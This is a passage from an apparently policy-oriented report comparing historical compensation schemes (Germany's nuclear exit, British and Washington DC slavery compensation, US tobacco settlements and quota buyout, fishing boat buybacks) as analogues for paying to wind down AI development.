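Vattenfall and RWE received €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer produce, a rate based on market conditions at the time of the deal. The rate was less generous than it looks because it included any interest owed since August 2011. At 4% annual interest, €33.22 in 2021 is worth about the same as €22 ten years earlier.

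E.ON still needed more allowances to keep its own reactors running until their closing dates, and agreed to buy 13 TWh from Vattenfall. E.ON refused to pay more than €13.92 per megawatt-hour, so the government added €19.30 to bring Vattenfall's price up to the common rate. The sale gave Vattenfall another €181 million, for a total of €1.606 billion. It saved the government the same amount, because the government would otherwise have had to compensate Vattenfall in full for that electricity.

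The government paid Vattenfall about 30% of the €4.7 billion the company had claimed. Anna Borg, its chief executive, accepted the deal but called it a "conservative implementation of the court decisions" in Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*. In *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, Boué (2021) argued that Germany had paid far too much. He put the claim at up to €7 billion but said that investors usually inflate such claims wildly, and that even if Vattenfall had won, it could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion, roughly what it received in the settlement.

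It is hard to tell how much the arbitration added to the compensation. RWE had no treaty claim and received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall, which suggests that the treaty did not get Vattenfall a higher rate. But the threat of a large award may have raised the rate for both. The constitutional court had objected to unequal treatment, so the government would have struggled to justify paying Vattenfall more than RWE for the same loss.

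E.ON received €42.5 million, much less than it had hoped for. In a 2016 statement reproduced in FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court on the 13th amendment*, the company said it had invested several hundred million euros to extend the lives of its plants. EnBW received almost twice as much as E.ON, although it had not joined the constitutional complaints.

In exchange for the money, the companies dropped every case and gave up the right to bring new ones over the accelerated exit. If they went to arbitration again, they would have to repay their compensation with interest. ICSID closed the Vattenfall case in November 2021 without deciding whether Germany had broken the treaty.

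Treaty claims have since become harder for EU companies to pursue against EU governments. In 2021, RWE filed one against the Netherlands over the country's coal exit, but dropped it after the German courts declared the arbitration inadmissible, according to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*. An American or Japanese owner with a suitable treaty could still bring a claim.

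### Closing first and paying a decade later

Germany shut the eight reactors in March 2011, and the companies were due to be paid in late 2021. The government could close the plants before paying because the owners had no power to keep them running. The owners could sue, but the constitutional court never suspended the closing dates, even after finding that parts of the law violated the owners' rights. A government facing an emergency can therefore act at once and resolve disputes over money later, provided it controls the technology and its courts treat unlawful losses as a matter for compensation.

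The 2021 payment ended the lawsuits but came too late to win the owners' consent. The 2002 agreement is a better test of whether compensation overcomes opposition, because the owners accepted an exit in return for a guaranteed amount of production. Their consent did not secure the exit, which a more sympathetic government postponed eight years later. The exit Germany imposed in 2011 lasted longer. The government let the last three reactors run a few months past the deadline during the energy crisis, but they closed in April 2023.

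Paying late also shifted the financial strain of the closures onto the owners. E.ON and RWE were among the largest energy companies in Germany, and Vattenfall was owned by the Swedish state, so they could afford ten years of waiting and legal fees. A smaller owner might have gone bankrupt before receiving anything, or settled early for much less.

### What the 2010 extension added to the bill

The direct cost of extending the plants' lives and then reversing that decision was the €142.5 million paid for devalued investments, about 6% of the settlement. The cost might have been higher, because the companies had also made payments under a separate agreement linked to the extension. The judges left any refund of those payments to be decided under that agreement.

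The other €2.286 billion was compensation for breaking the promise made in 2002. If parliament had never granted the extension but had set the same closing dates after Fukushima, Vattenfall and RWE would still have had unusable allowances and much the same claim.

Compensation could have been much higher if the judges had also protected the allowances granted in 2010. At the settlement's rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, the cancelled 1,804 TWh would have cost about €60 billion. This is a rough estimate, because the companies would have produced the electricity over many years and a court could have set a lower rate. The amount owed depended heavily on how the companies had acquired each right. Germany had to compensate owners for breaking a promise they had received in return for accepting an exit, but it could withdraw the 2010 allowances, a recent political favour, almost for free. A government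 that wins owners over by guaranteeing them a long transition will owe them more if an emergency later forces it to shorten that transition.

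## Paying slaveholders: Britain in 1833 and Washington, DC, in 1862

Slavery was an institution, not a technology, and its victims had the most at stake in ending it. This report includes it because Britain's abolition of colonial slavery is the largest well-documented example of a state paying owners to accept abolition.

In August 1833 Parliament passed an Act to free more than 800,000 people in the Caribbean, Mauritius and the Cape of Good Hope. It granted their owners £20 million (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*), equal to about 41% of the £48.8 million the British government spent that year (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government loan*). The grant was 5% of national output (Leon-Ablan 2024, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*), which is a more useful measure for the cost of an AI buyout. 5% of Britain's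 economy today would be about £114 billion.

### How a loan became a gift

The government first offered the planters a £15 million loan at 4% interest. By June 1833 it had turned this into a £20 million gift, which the House of Commons approved by 304 votes to 56, as The Spectator reported that week.

MPs disagreed about how much the owners would lose. In the June debate, recorded in Hansard, George Pryme thought £17 million would cover the loss. Viscount Sandon wanted £25 million. He expected the planters to lose a quarter of their labour and so about £2.5 million a year in exports, whereas £20 million invested at 5% would bring them only £1 million a year. Major Beauclerk proposed waiting a year, measuring the actual loss and paying that amount, even if it came to more than £20 million. Germany adopted a similar arrangement for part of LEAG's compensation almost two centuries later.

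On 30 July Sir Eardley Wilmot tried to cut the grant back to £15 million. According to Hansard, he argued that the government had added £5 million to "purchase the concurrence" of the planters but had not got it. He believed two-thirds of them still opposed the bill. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, answered that MPs had since cut five years from the unpaid labour promised to the planters. He also warned that Jamaica would forfeit its share of the money if it resisted.

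Stanley's warning was credible because the government intended to pay only after abolition had taken effect. Lord Althorp, the finance minister, had told MPs in June that he would not hand over the money and then trust the colonial legislatures to do their part. Barbados and the Virgin Islands were slow to ratify the Act, and Anson and Bennett found that owners there waited longer for their compensation.

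### Putting a price on people

The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) divided the £20 million among 19 colonies. Commissioners multiplied the number of registered slaves in each colony by their average sale price over the eight years to the end of 1830, then gave the colony a share in proportion to the result. Within each colony, they sorted enslaved people into classes, separating field workers from others, and set an average value for each class.

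The cash covered less than half of these values. Commissioners valued the 68,613 people enslaved in Mauritius at an average of £69 14s each, or about £4.8 million altogether, and allotted their owners £2.1 million, about 44% of that total. Because the Act divided the fund proportionally, the same percentage applied everywhere, which implies a total value of roughly £45 million across all the colonies covered.

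Three awards recorded by Anson and Bennett, and by Draper in *The Price of Emancipation*, show that the amount per person varied widely between colonies.

| Owner | Colony | People enslaved | Award | Award per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Beckles Hyndman | British Guiana | 791 | £41,544 | £53 |
| Charles Millien | Mauritius | 474 | £14,466 | £31 |
| Reid, Irving & Co. | Virgin Islands | 1,229 | £17,894 | £15 |

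Buyers had paid more for enslaved people in newer colonies such as British Guiana, where plantations were productive, than in older ones with exhausted soil. Slaveholders in the newer colonies therefore received more compensation per enslaved person.

Whether the owners were overpaid also depends on the date of the valuation, as with German lignite. The valuation period ended before the Baptist War, a huge revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32, and Leon-Ablan found that the price of enslaved people in Jamaica fell after a large revolt. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, told MPs that £20 million was far more than the slaves were worth by 1833. He said that if the government waited a year, it could buy emancipation for a quarter of the price. Owners received 44% of an average price from the 1820s, which may have been a much larger share of what a buyer would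 have paid in 1833.

### The unpaid apprenticeship

The owners received labour as well as cash. According to the Irish Statute Book's text of the 1833 Act, every enslaved person aged six or over became an "apprenticed labourer" on 1 August 1834 and had to keep working for their former owner. The government had wanted this to last 12 years, but the Act limited it to six years for field workers and four for everyone else.

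Field workers owed up to 45 hours of work a week. They got no wages, only the food, clothing, lodging and medical care that owners already had to provide for slaves. Owners could sell the right to an apprentice's labour. Apprentices could buy their way out early, even against the owner's wishes, by paying the appraised value of their remaining time. The law had already declared them free, and the government was also compensating the owners they paid.

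Some MPs, including Charles Buller, objected at once to paying in full for freedom that would arrive only gradually. Another complained, in a debate recorded in Hansard, that the planters had obtained "an enormous compensation", and said he would gladly have given them £20 million in return for complete emancipation.

Apprenticeship ended early. Barbados released its field workers on 1 August 1838, two years ahead of schedule, under *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers* (held by UNB Libraries). The rest of the British Caribbean ended the system on or before that date. Even so, hundreds of thousands of people had worked without pay for up to four years to reduce what abolition cost their owners.

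### Who paid and who collected

In August 1835 the government borrowed £15 million from a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore. It raised the other £5 million by issuing more of an existing government stock. Althorp planned to cover the interest with a tax on colonial produce. His critics pointed out that a higher duty on sugar would fall heavily on working people, who had never owned a slave. The Treasury announced in a 2018 tweet, quoted by Shepherd and Reid, that it had finished repaying the debt only in February 2015.

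Payments began in August 1835, a year after abolition. Most owners used agents in London to collect the money, and those paid in stock generally sold it straight away. Anson and Bennett infer that these owners needed cash more than a long-term investment. Disputed claims took longer, and in Mauritius, the Cape and the Virgin Islands about 15% of the money went through a separate account for cases that the commissioners or the courts had yet to settle.

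Researchers at University College London have used the commissioners' records to identify the claimants. There were about 47,000, according to McClelland (2022), and roughly half of the money went to people in Britain. Some were large planters, and others were merchants and bankers who had taken over estates when borrowers defaulted. Many more were small owners, including widows and clergymen, who might have inherited two or three people they had never met and rented them out. *Unconscious Stipendiaries of This Wicked System* (Young, 2026) shows that women were crucial in bringing this wealth into British society.

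The commissioners also had to consider claims from creditors and under wills, so the apparent owner might get nothing. The heir to Sir William Young's Caribbean estates lost the compensation to mortgage lenders and others with earlier claims. Draper describes a "feeding frenzy" in which thousands of Britons came forward to claim ownership of people once the state had put a price on it.

### Whether the money won votes

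By 1823 Buxton had accepted that abolition would involve compensation. The state already paid when it took land by compulsory purchase, and slaveholders regarded the people they held as property in the same sense as land. In 1833 Buxton defended the £20 million in compensation by arguing that, without emancipation, Britain would spend more than that on soldiers to fight "men who were merely asserting their natural rights".

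Leon-Ablan's draft study suggests why slaveholders may have come to support abolition. Among MPs from 192 English and Welsh boroughs, those with more constituents who owned slaves in colonies that had experienced revolts were more likely to vote for abolition, and this effect accounts for 37 to 43 votes. He argues that revolts made slaves a worse investment, while few people in Britain wanted to buy Caribbean property, so it became attractive to exchange a risky, hard-to-sell asset for government money. Boroughs with more of these owners also sent more petitions for abolition in the year after a revolt.

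But the study measures the effect of revolts, not of compensation. Every owner was offered payment, so nobody can compare their MPs with those of owners who were offered none. The June vote on the £20 million would also have passed easily without 43 of its supporters. By then MPs were under great public pressure to abolish slavery, and a recent electoral reform had brought in new members with different views.

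The payment may have mattered more in the colonies. Parliament could outvote the planters in London, but it needed local assemblies and officials to carry out abolition thousands of miles away. Leon-Ablan notes that the prospect of compensation made colonies such as Jamaica less likely to declare independence to keep slavery. Hall, Draper and colleagues (2014), in *Legacies of British Slave-Ownership*, conclude that the owners still had enough influence to win major concessions in return for accepting abolition. The owners could no longer stop abolition, but they could make it slower and more violent, and Parliament paid the £20 million partly to prevent that.

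### Washington, DC

Washington, DC, was the only place in the United States where the federal government paid slaveholders to free people. President Abraham Lincoln signed the law on 16 April 1862, a year into the Civil War. It freed everyone enslaved in the district immediately, with no apprenticeship, and set aside up to $1 million to pay their owners an average of no more than $300 for each person freed.

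Owners had 90 days to apply and had to swear loyalty to the Union. Three commissioners examined each claim. They hired a Baltimore slave dealer to estimate what each person would have sold for, then scaled the estimates down to fit the limit. They approved 930 petitions in full or in part, covering 2,989 people, so the $300 limit kept the total for those claims below $900,000. Some owners did not apply, and in July Congress passed a second law that let the people they had held apply for their own certificates of freedom. It also let Black witnesses testify.

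Washington's slaveholders could not block emancipation because Congress governed the district directly and most members from the slave states had left to join the Confederacy. The federal government freed the enslaved people before compensating slaveholders, much as Germany closed its reactors in 2011 before compensating their owners. But the federal government paid within about a year, and it had fixed the maximum cost in advance.

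### Lincoln's offers to the border states

Lincoln hoped to extend the bargain to Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri, slave states that had stayed in the Union. He did not think the federal government had the power to abolish slavery in a loyal state, so he needed their agreement. He reasoned that if they gave up slavery, the Confederacy would lose hope of their joining it.

Lincoln began with Delaware, where only 1,798 people were still enslaved. In late 1861 he drafted a plan to pay the state $719,200, or $400 for each enslaved person, in instalments over 31 years. Slavery would end gradually, with the last people freed by 1893. His allies in Delaware counted votes in the legislature and expected to lose, so they never formally introduced the bill. Opponents resented federal interference and doubted that the money would arrive.

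Slavery was already a small part of Delaware's economy, so the price was probably not the main obstacle. Many white residents who owned no slaves feared that emancipation would lead to equality for Black people, and Lincoln's plan would have paid them nothing.

In March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to promise financial help to any state that adopted gradual abolition. He told a sceptical senator that freeing everyone enslaved in the four border states and Washington at $400 each would cost about $173 million, less than the government spent on 87 days of war. Congress made the promise in April but provided no money. In July Lincoln warned congressmen from the border states that the war would soon destroy slavery anyway and leave slaveholders with nothing. Most still refused. They defended each state's right to decide for itself, said the country could not afford the plan, and pointed out that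 Congress had not funded it.

Lincoln's warning proved correct. Maryland abolished slavery in 1864 and Missouri in January 1865, and neither paid the owners. Delaware and Kentucky kept slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it across the country in December 1865. Britain had offered its planters a definite sum when they could see that abolition was coming, whereas the border states received a vague promise when many of their politicians still thought they could keep slavery.

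### What it would have cost to free everyone

Claudia Goldin, an economic historian, estimated in *The Economics of Emancipation* (1973) that buying the freedom of all enslaved Americans in 1860 would have cost about $2.7 billion, or about $680 for each of almost 4 million people. She multiplied the market prices for men and women of different ages by the number of enslaved people in each group.

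The federal government spent about $63 million in 1860, so the purchase would have cost more than forty times its annual budget. Britain's grant was less than half of its annual budget. A gradual plan would have been cheaper for taxpayers, but mainly because owners would have kept people's labour for longer, as they did under British apprenticeship.

Goldin and Frank Lewis later estimated that the direct cost of the Civil War was well over twice the $2.7 billion price of a buyout, but nobody in 1860 knew what the war would cost. Slaveholders weren't looking to sell either. Slave prices were high because owners expected slavery to last, and the Southern states seceded to protect it.

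### Paying the wrongdoer and not the victim

Britain paid the slaveholders £20 million, but, as Draper writes, "the enslaved received nothing". Washington's law offered freed people up to $100 each, but only if they left the country. The Treasury's tweet said that British taxpayers had helped to "end the slave trade". Shepherd and Reid, who study the history of Caribbean slavery, rejected that claim.

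Compensation also affected how slaveholders saw themselves. Hall and colleagues argue that by paying, Parliament accepted that the state had sanctioned slavery and that the nation should bear the cost of ending it. The owners saw no reason to feel individually guilty and soon joined in celebrating Britain's moral superiority over countries that still had slaves.

Buxton defended the payment on the grounds that it would end slavery sooner and with less bloodshed. This is a serious argument, especially from a man who thought the price was far too high and expected it to fall. Each year of haggling would have meant another year of slavery for 800,000 people. But the argument justifies only paying the owners, not leaving the victims without compensation. It also counts against apprenticeship, which won the owners' acceptance by giving them more years of forced labour. Enslaved people had helped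 bring about abolition by revolting, but they had no votes in Parliament and no part in the negotiations.

The record only partly supports Buxton's claim. Britain abolished slavery without a war within a year of agreeing to pay, but public pressure and the fear of further revolts might soon have forced abolition anyway. In Washington, compensation may have made the law easier to pass, though the owners could not have blocked it. The offer failed in the border states. Kentucky's slaveholders turned down payment in 1862 and got nothing in 1865, but many of the people they held remained enslaved until then.

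## US tobacco: the 1998 settlement and the 2004 grower buyout

In 1998 the biggest US cigarette companies agreed to pay state governments every year, indefinitely, to end a wave of lawsuits. In 2004 Congress agreed to pay farmers and landowners when it ended tobacco quotas, which were rights to sell a fixed amount of tobacco at a supported price. Only the 2004 deal compensated people for a loss caused by a reform. The 1998 deal is relevant because it gave state governments a share of the industry's income while they were trying to shrink the industry.

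### What the cigarette companies paid for

From the mid-1990s, states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Smoking-related health care cost more than $50 billion in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The states also accused the companies of hiding the dangers of tobacco and manipulating nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted.

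In November 1998, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, Washington, DC, and five US territories. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Tobacco Settlement*. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled separately for $40 billion over 25 years.

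In return, the states dropped their claims. The companies also accepted limits on marketing, including bans on cartoons in advertisements, most outdoor advertising and payments to show cigarettes in films. They agreed to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, and not to oppose certain new laws, such as limits on young people's access to vending machines. These terms appear in the full text, the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*. The agreement did not limit how many cigarettes the companies could sell to adults.

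### Payments that fall with smoking

The agreement sets a base payment for each year, which reached $9 billion in 2008 and stays there permanently, before annual increases. An independent auditor applies an increase for each year of 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater, and the increases compound. The companies divide the bill according to their current market shares.

The auditor then compares the number of cigarettes the original companies shipped with the 1997 level of about 476 billion. If shipments have fallen, the payment falls by 98% of the percentage drop, so halving shipments cuts the payment by 49%. If the companies' cigarette profits have grown faster than inflation since 1996, the states can recover some of this reduction, up to a quarter of the extra profit.

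*Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) records what the states received.

| $ billion | Base amount | Base with 3% annual increases | Actual payments to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 5.1 |

Falling sales explain most of the growing gap between the last two columns. The rest comes from other deductions, including one for the four states that settled separately, and from disputes over what the companies owed. The 2026 payment was the smallest since 1999. By April 2026 the states had received $176.4 billion, about $30 billion less than the sum announced for the first 25 years.

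At 2026 rates, the companies owe roughly 80 cents less, before other deductions, for each pack that smokers give up. The settlement therefore works much like a tax on cigarettes, and the companies passed the cost on to smokers by raising prices. In *Tobacco Settlement*, testimony to a Senate committee, GAO official Shames (2007) attributed most of the 6.5% fall in tobacco consumption in 1999 to those price rises.

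### Protection from cheaper rivals

A cigarette maker that had not signed the agreement owed nothing under it and could undercut those that had. If smokers switched to its brands, the states would lose revenue without any improvement in public health, and the companies that had signed would lose customers. The agreement therefore gave the states a strong incentive to prevent this form of leakage.

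If the signatories' combined market share falls eight percentage points below its 1997 level, the formula excludes the first two points and multiplies the other six by three, which cuts the companies' payments by 18%. The cut applies only if a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant cause of the lost share.

A state is exempt from the cut if it passes and diligently enforces a law that removes the outsiders' cost advantage. The model law attached to the agreement does this by making outsiders pay a similar amount per cigarette into escrow. The remaining states absorb the exempt states' portion of the cut as well as their own. In the example above, if states entitled to half the money are exempt, the rest lose 36% instead of 18%. If nearly every state is exempt, the few that are not can lose their entire payment for the year.

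Each state therefore had a financial reason to police the competitors of the companies it had sued. Proving that it had done so could take many years. In 2006 several companies cut their payments by a total of about $800 million, and many states went to court to recover the money. A later deal with 19 states released $4 billion, according to CSP Daily News' *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*. New York recovered most of the $550 million held in escrow during a decade-long dispute, according to the same trade publication's *New York, Tobacco Cos. Settle MSA Disputes*.

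### Whether the states came to depend on smokers

The agreement let the states spend the money on anything. Shames found that between 2000 and 2005 they allocated 30% of it to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and only 3.5% to reducing tobacco use. In the 2004 fiscal year, 44% went to budget shortfalls.

Some states did not want to wait for the annual settlement payments. By 2005, 15 of them had raised about $16 billion by selling bonds that they would repay from future payments.

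Several states built the payments into their ordinary budgets. Kansas appropriates the money each year before it arrives and reimburses itself the following April, according to Western Kansas News. In Missouri, services for the poor and sick came to depend partly on the payments, and so on cigarette sales. The state's payment fell from $135 million in 2013 to about $66 million in 2014 because of a dispute over its treatment of manufacturers outside the settlement. When such adjustments reduced its income, Missouri withheld more than $35 million from its mental health, health and social services departments, according to the Missouri Foundation for Health's *Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Factsheet* (2016).

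Critics also point to how little the states spend on helping people quit. In the 2026 fiscal year, prevention programmes will get 3.4% of the $21.7 billion that states collect from settlements and tobacco taxes, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. States might spend so little because they want to protect their tobacco income, or because they have other uses for the money.

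The same organisation's figures are also evidence against the claim that the settlement made states less willing to reduce smoking. Only Arizona, California and Massachusetts spent anything on prevention before 1999, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. Total state spending rose to $750 million in 2002, fell to $457 million in 2012 and recovered to $729 million in 2026. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real recovery is smaller, but states still spend far more than they did before the settlement.

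States already had a financial interest in cigarette sales before the settlement, because they taxed tobacco. Settlement payments to the 46 states in 2026 amounted to less than a quarter of the $21.7 billion. States also save on health care when people stop smoking, although many of those savings come years later and some go to private insurers or the federal government.

Selling bonds can reduce a state's financial stake in cigarette sales. When Washington State's Tobacco Settlement Authority issued bonds in 2018, it pledged a share of settlement receipts to repay them. If smoking falls faster than expected, investors bear much of the loss on that share. But this gives the investors a stake in cigarette sales too, and a state that hopes to borrow from them again has a reason to consider their interests.

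There is therefore strong evidence that states depended on the settlement money, but much weaker evidence that they kept people smoking to protect it. The best proof would be a state that rejected a tobacco tax or a smoking ban because of the settlement money. Low spending on prevention is not enough to show this, since states neglected prevention before they had settlement money to protect.

### The right to sell tobacco

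The settlement threatened tobacco growers as well as cigarette companies, because fewer smokers would mean less demand for leaf. The companies acknowledged this in the agreement and promised to meet political leaders from the growing states within 30 days. They later made separate payments to growers, but the federal programme meant to protect growers was a larger problem for them.

Since the 1930s the government had kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much farmers could sell. A quota gave a farm's owner the right to sell a certain number of pounds each year. Owners could lease their quota to someone else who grew tobacco, so even people who had never planted a crop could earn income from it. Abolishing the programme without compensation would have destroyed the value of every quota at once.

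Many people would have felt that loss. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program To End*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, reports about 437,000 quota owners and 57,000 active producers. Even if every producer owned a quota, at least 380,000 owners did not grow tobacco. Politicians in tobacco states therefore had to answer to many landowners as well as to farmers.

The programme was failing by then. High prices led cigarette makers in the United States and abroad to buy cheaper foreign leaf. The government responded to the lower demand by cutting quotas, which reduced the income of the people the programme was meant to support. Farmers who leased quota also had to pay rent on it, which made it harder for them to compete with growers abroad. Quota owners could still hope to keep the programme alive, but the quotas they owned were likely to keep shrinking.

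### Ten dollars a pound

A presidential commission recommended a buyout in May 2001, and Philip Morris backed the idea. Several bills then failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. Two of the 2003 proposals would have paid lump sums of $8 a pound to quota owners and $4 a pound to active producers, at a total cost of roughly $15 billion.

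The version that became law on 22 October 2004 was less generous. It paid owners $7 for each pound of quota they had held in 2002, and producers $3 for each pound they had been entitled to market that year. Farmers who owned all the quota they used received both. The government would pay the $9.6 billion total in ten equal annual instalments. Another $500 million for disposing of leftover tobacco stocks brought the spending limit to $10.14 billion, according to Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005).

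If the two kinds of payment covered about the same number of pounds, owners received roughly $6.7 billion and producers $2.9 billion. That would be about $15,000 for the average owner and $50,000 for the average producer, spread over ten years. Most of the compensation for ending the farm programme therefore went to owners of the right to sell tobacco, most of whom did not grow it.

Spreading the payments over ten years reduced their value. At a discount rate of 5%, ten yearly payments of 70 cents have a present value of about $5.40, not $7. An owner who had been leasing out quota for less than 70 cents a pound would still earn more from the buyout each year, but that income would stop after ten years. Congress also protected owners from later quota cuts by basing the payments on 2002 quotas.

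North Carolina expected to benefit most. *Tobacco Buy-Out*, a guide for constituents in the state's First Congressional District, predicted more than $600 million for the district and $4 billion for the state, about two-fifths of all the money for owners and producers.

### Why the manufacturers paid

Congress charged the buyout's cost to companies that made or imported tobacco products. The Congressional Research Service (2004) had pointed out that such financing would remove any harm to the federal budget. This avoided the budget objection that had helped defeat the 1985 farm buyout proposal. Owners also had less reason to fear that a later Congress would cancel their instalments to save money, because cancelling them would mainly have helped the tobacco companies.

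A levy of about $1 billion a year was small compared with the companies' sales. Spread over the 476 billion cigarettes shipped in 1997, it would come to a little over four cents a pack. The companies could pass some of that on to smokers, as they had done with the cost of the settlement.

Manufacturers benefited from the buyout they funded, because without quotas and price supports American growers would have to sell leaf more cheaply. The buyout also gave manufacturers an argument for ending the payments they had promised growers after 1998. When it passed, they sued to recover what they had paid for 2004, although growers would get nothing from the buyout until 2005. Virginia Cooperative Extension reported that the courts had sided with the manufacturers and that the case was on appeal to North Carolina's Supreme Court.

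Through the levy, the tobacco companies paid to end a programme that had raised their costs, and they kept the right to make and sell cigarettes. The levy was therefore easier to accept than having to finance their own industry's closure, as an industry-funded pool for AI might require.

### What happened to the farms

The government bought back recipients' right to a protected market but did not require them to stop growing tobacco. From the 2005 crop onwards, anyone could grow as much as they liked anywhere in the country (Congressional Research Service, 2005). A farmer could take $10 a pound for giving up a quota and plant tobacco again the following spring.

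Many small growers stopped growing tobacco after the buyout. They had relied on high prices to make a few acres worth planting, and larger farms could produce leaf more cheaply once they no longer needed to own or lease quota. PolicyRisk (2026), an unsigned online guide, says that production moved to fewer, larger farms and that small tobacco plots stopped supporting thousands of families in rural Appalachia. One would expect this after the quotas were removed, but it is weak evidence of how much of the change the buyout caused, because foreign competition and falling demand would have driven out some of these farmers under the old programme too.

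The number of farms fell, but output did not have to, because the remaining farms could expand. The federal price floor ended, leaving growers dependent on contracts with manufacturers and exposed to foreign competition. The buyout money helped small farmers adjust, whether by retiring, paying off debts or growing something else. But a tenant who had leased most of his quota got only $3 a pound for it, while the landlord got $7 and kept the land.

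### The half of the bargain that Congress dropped

Some public health advocates saw the buyout as a way to win votes for regulating cigarettes. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not regulate tobacco under existing law, so the agency needed a new law from Congress. Politicians from tobacco states wanted money for growers, so putting both measures in one bill gave each side a reason to vote for what the other wanted.

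In the summer of 2004, the House and Senate attached different buyouts to a corporate tax bill. The Senate's version combined payments to growers with FDA regulation of tobacco, while the House's contained only the payments. Negotiators merging the bills kept the buyout and dropped the regulation. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center, which followed the bills on behalf of farmers, called this a favourable compromise. Health advocates, however, lost the regulation they wanted and, once the buyout passed on its own, their best means of getting it.

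Congress was still debating whether the FDA should regulate tobacco when Shames testified in February 2007, and it gave the agency that power only in June 2009, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. By then the buyout had ended the quotas that farm-state politicians used to defend, which may have weakened the opposition. Philip Morris also supported the law. But both of North Carolina's senators voted against it, even though their state had benefited most from the buyout.

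The 2009 law lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing, but forbids it to ban them outright or require zero nicotine. The $10 billion buyout in 2004 had ended a price-support programme and bought out a large group of people with a stake in defending it, but it had not secured anyone's agreement to end smoking. Congress paid the growers without first requiring their representatives to accept regulation, so it could not use the same money to win those representatives' votes five years later.

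## Fishing boat buybacks and the return of paid-off capacity

Unlike American tobacco farmers, who could take the buyout money and keep growing tobacco, fishermen who accept a buyback have to give up a boat, a licence or both. Even so, fleets have often regained much of the catching power that governments paid to remove.

### Why governments pay boats to leave

A fish belongs to nobody until someone catches it, so a boat owner who catches less mostly leaves more for rivals. Each owner therefore has a reason to buy a larger boat or better equipment, a contest that GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) calls the "race to fish". The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* explains that without enforceable limits on access or catches, fleets grow beyond what the fish population can sustain.

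Owners then struggle to pay for boats that can't catch enough, and governments come under pressure to let them catch more. In 2010, official catch limits in the north-east Atlantic were 34% above the level needed to sustain catches, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Have EU measures contributed to adapting the capacity of the fishing fleets* (2011). A buyback can ease both problems by paying some owners to leave, so that those who stay have fewer competitors.

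The European Commission (2013) estimated that the EU would spend close to €1.3 billion on scrapping boats between 2000 and 2015. Most buyback money goes to owners, even when taxpayers provide it, and crew members usually get nothing. One exception was Italy's buyout of clam dredgers, which paid €130,000 for each boat and €6,500 to each crew member who quit, according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a survey of programmes around the world.

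### Choosing boats by reverse auction

Governments often choose which boats to buy by reverse auction, the method Germany used for its hard coal plants. Owners submit confidential bids, and the government accepts the lowest ones until it has spent its budget or removed enough boats. The lowest price an owner will accept is roughly the profit the boat would still have earned, plus the cost of scrapping it, minus its scrap value.

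The result of a buyback depends on how the government compares bids. Suppose two boats are the same size. One lands €400,000 of fish a year and its owner would leave for €400,000. The other lands €50,000 and its owner wants €100,000. If the government looks for the lowest price per ton of boat, it will buy the second, paying €2 for each euro of annual catch it removes instead of the €1 it would have paid with the first.

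Texas ran its shrimp buyback in at least 12 rounds. The state estimated each licence's value and first bought those with the lowest asking prices relative to that estimate. Repeated rounds help both sides learn what a reasonable price is, but they give owners a reason to wait, since each retired licence can make the others more valuable.

Many European governments bought out boats without holding auctions, and most of those that the auditors examined set the payment by the boat's size alone. In 2010 the owner of a boat of 100 gross tons (a measure of enclosed volume) would have received between about €450,000 and €750,000, depending on the country and the type of fishing, however little the boat caught.

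### How the capacity comes back

The owners most willing to sell are often those with the least to give up. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* found that the boats sold were often old, in poor repair and bad at catching fish, and that many of their owners were close to retirement. The European Court of Auditors found that cod made up no more than 0.4% of the landings of three French boats scrapped under a scheme for Celtic Sea cod. Spain overcompensated one owner, paying €1.6 million for a boat that had not fished since a severe fire nine months before the application.

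Other fishermen may hold licences they rarely use, in case fishing becomes more profitable. A successful buyback can make it more profitable by leaving more fish for each remaining boat. If the government has not cancelled the rarely used licences, their holders can then fish more and replace the boats it bought.

The boats that stay in the fleet also improve as owners install stronger engines, better nets and fish-finding electronics. The EU subsidised some of this work while paying to shrink the fleet. It was supposed to fund only improvements that did not help boats catch more, but one British skipper told the auditors that his new propulsion system had made his boat faster and increased his catch.

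Boat owners can put buyback money back into fishing. Under a scheme set up when fuel prices rose in 2008, Denmark required owners who took money to scrap a boat to spend at least as much on modernising boats or buying new ones. Denmark reported a 43% cut in capacity, but its starting figure included unused rights to add boats. Auditors found that the tonnage of the actual boats had risen by 16%.

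Boats and fishermen can also move elsewhere. Norway let owners sell their boats abroad, where the boats could add to another country's overfishing. Even if a country scraps its boats, foreign fleets may catch the fish those boats leave behind. When Italy bought out boats that caught swordfish with drift nets, other Mediterranean countries were able to expand their fleets. Such leakage would also matter if one country shut down its AI systems while foreign developers kept theirs running.

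### A reduction that lasts less than three years

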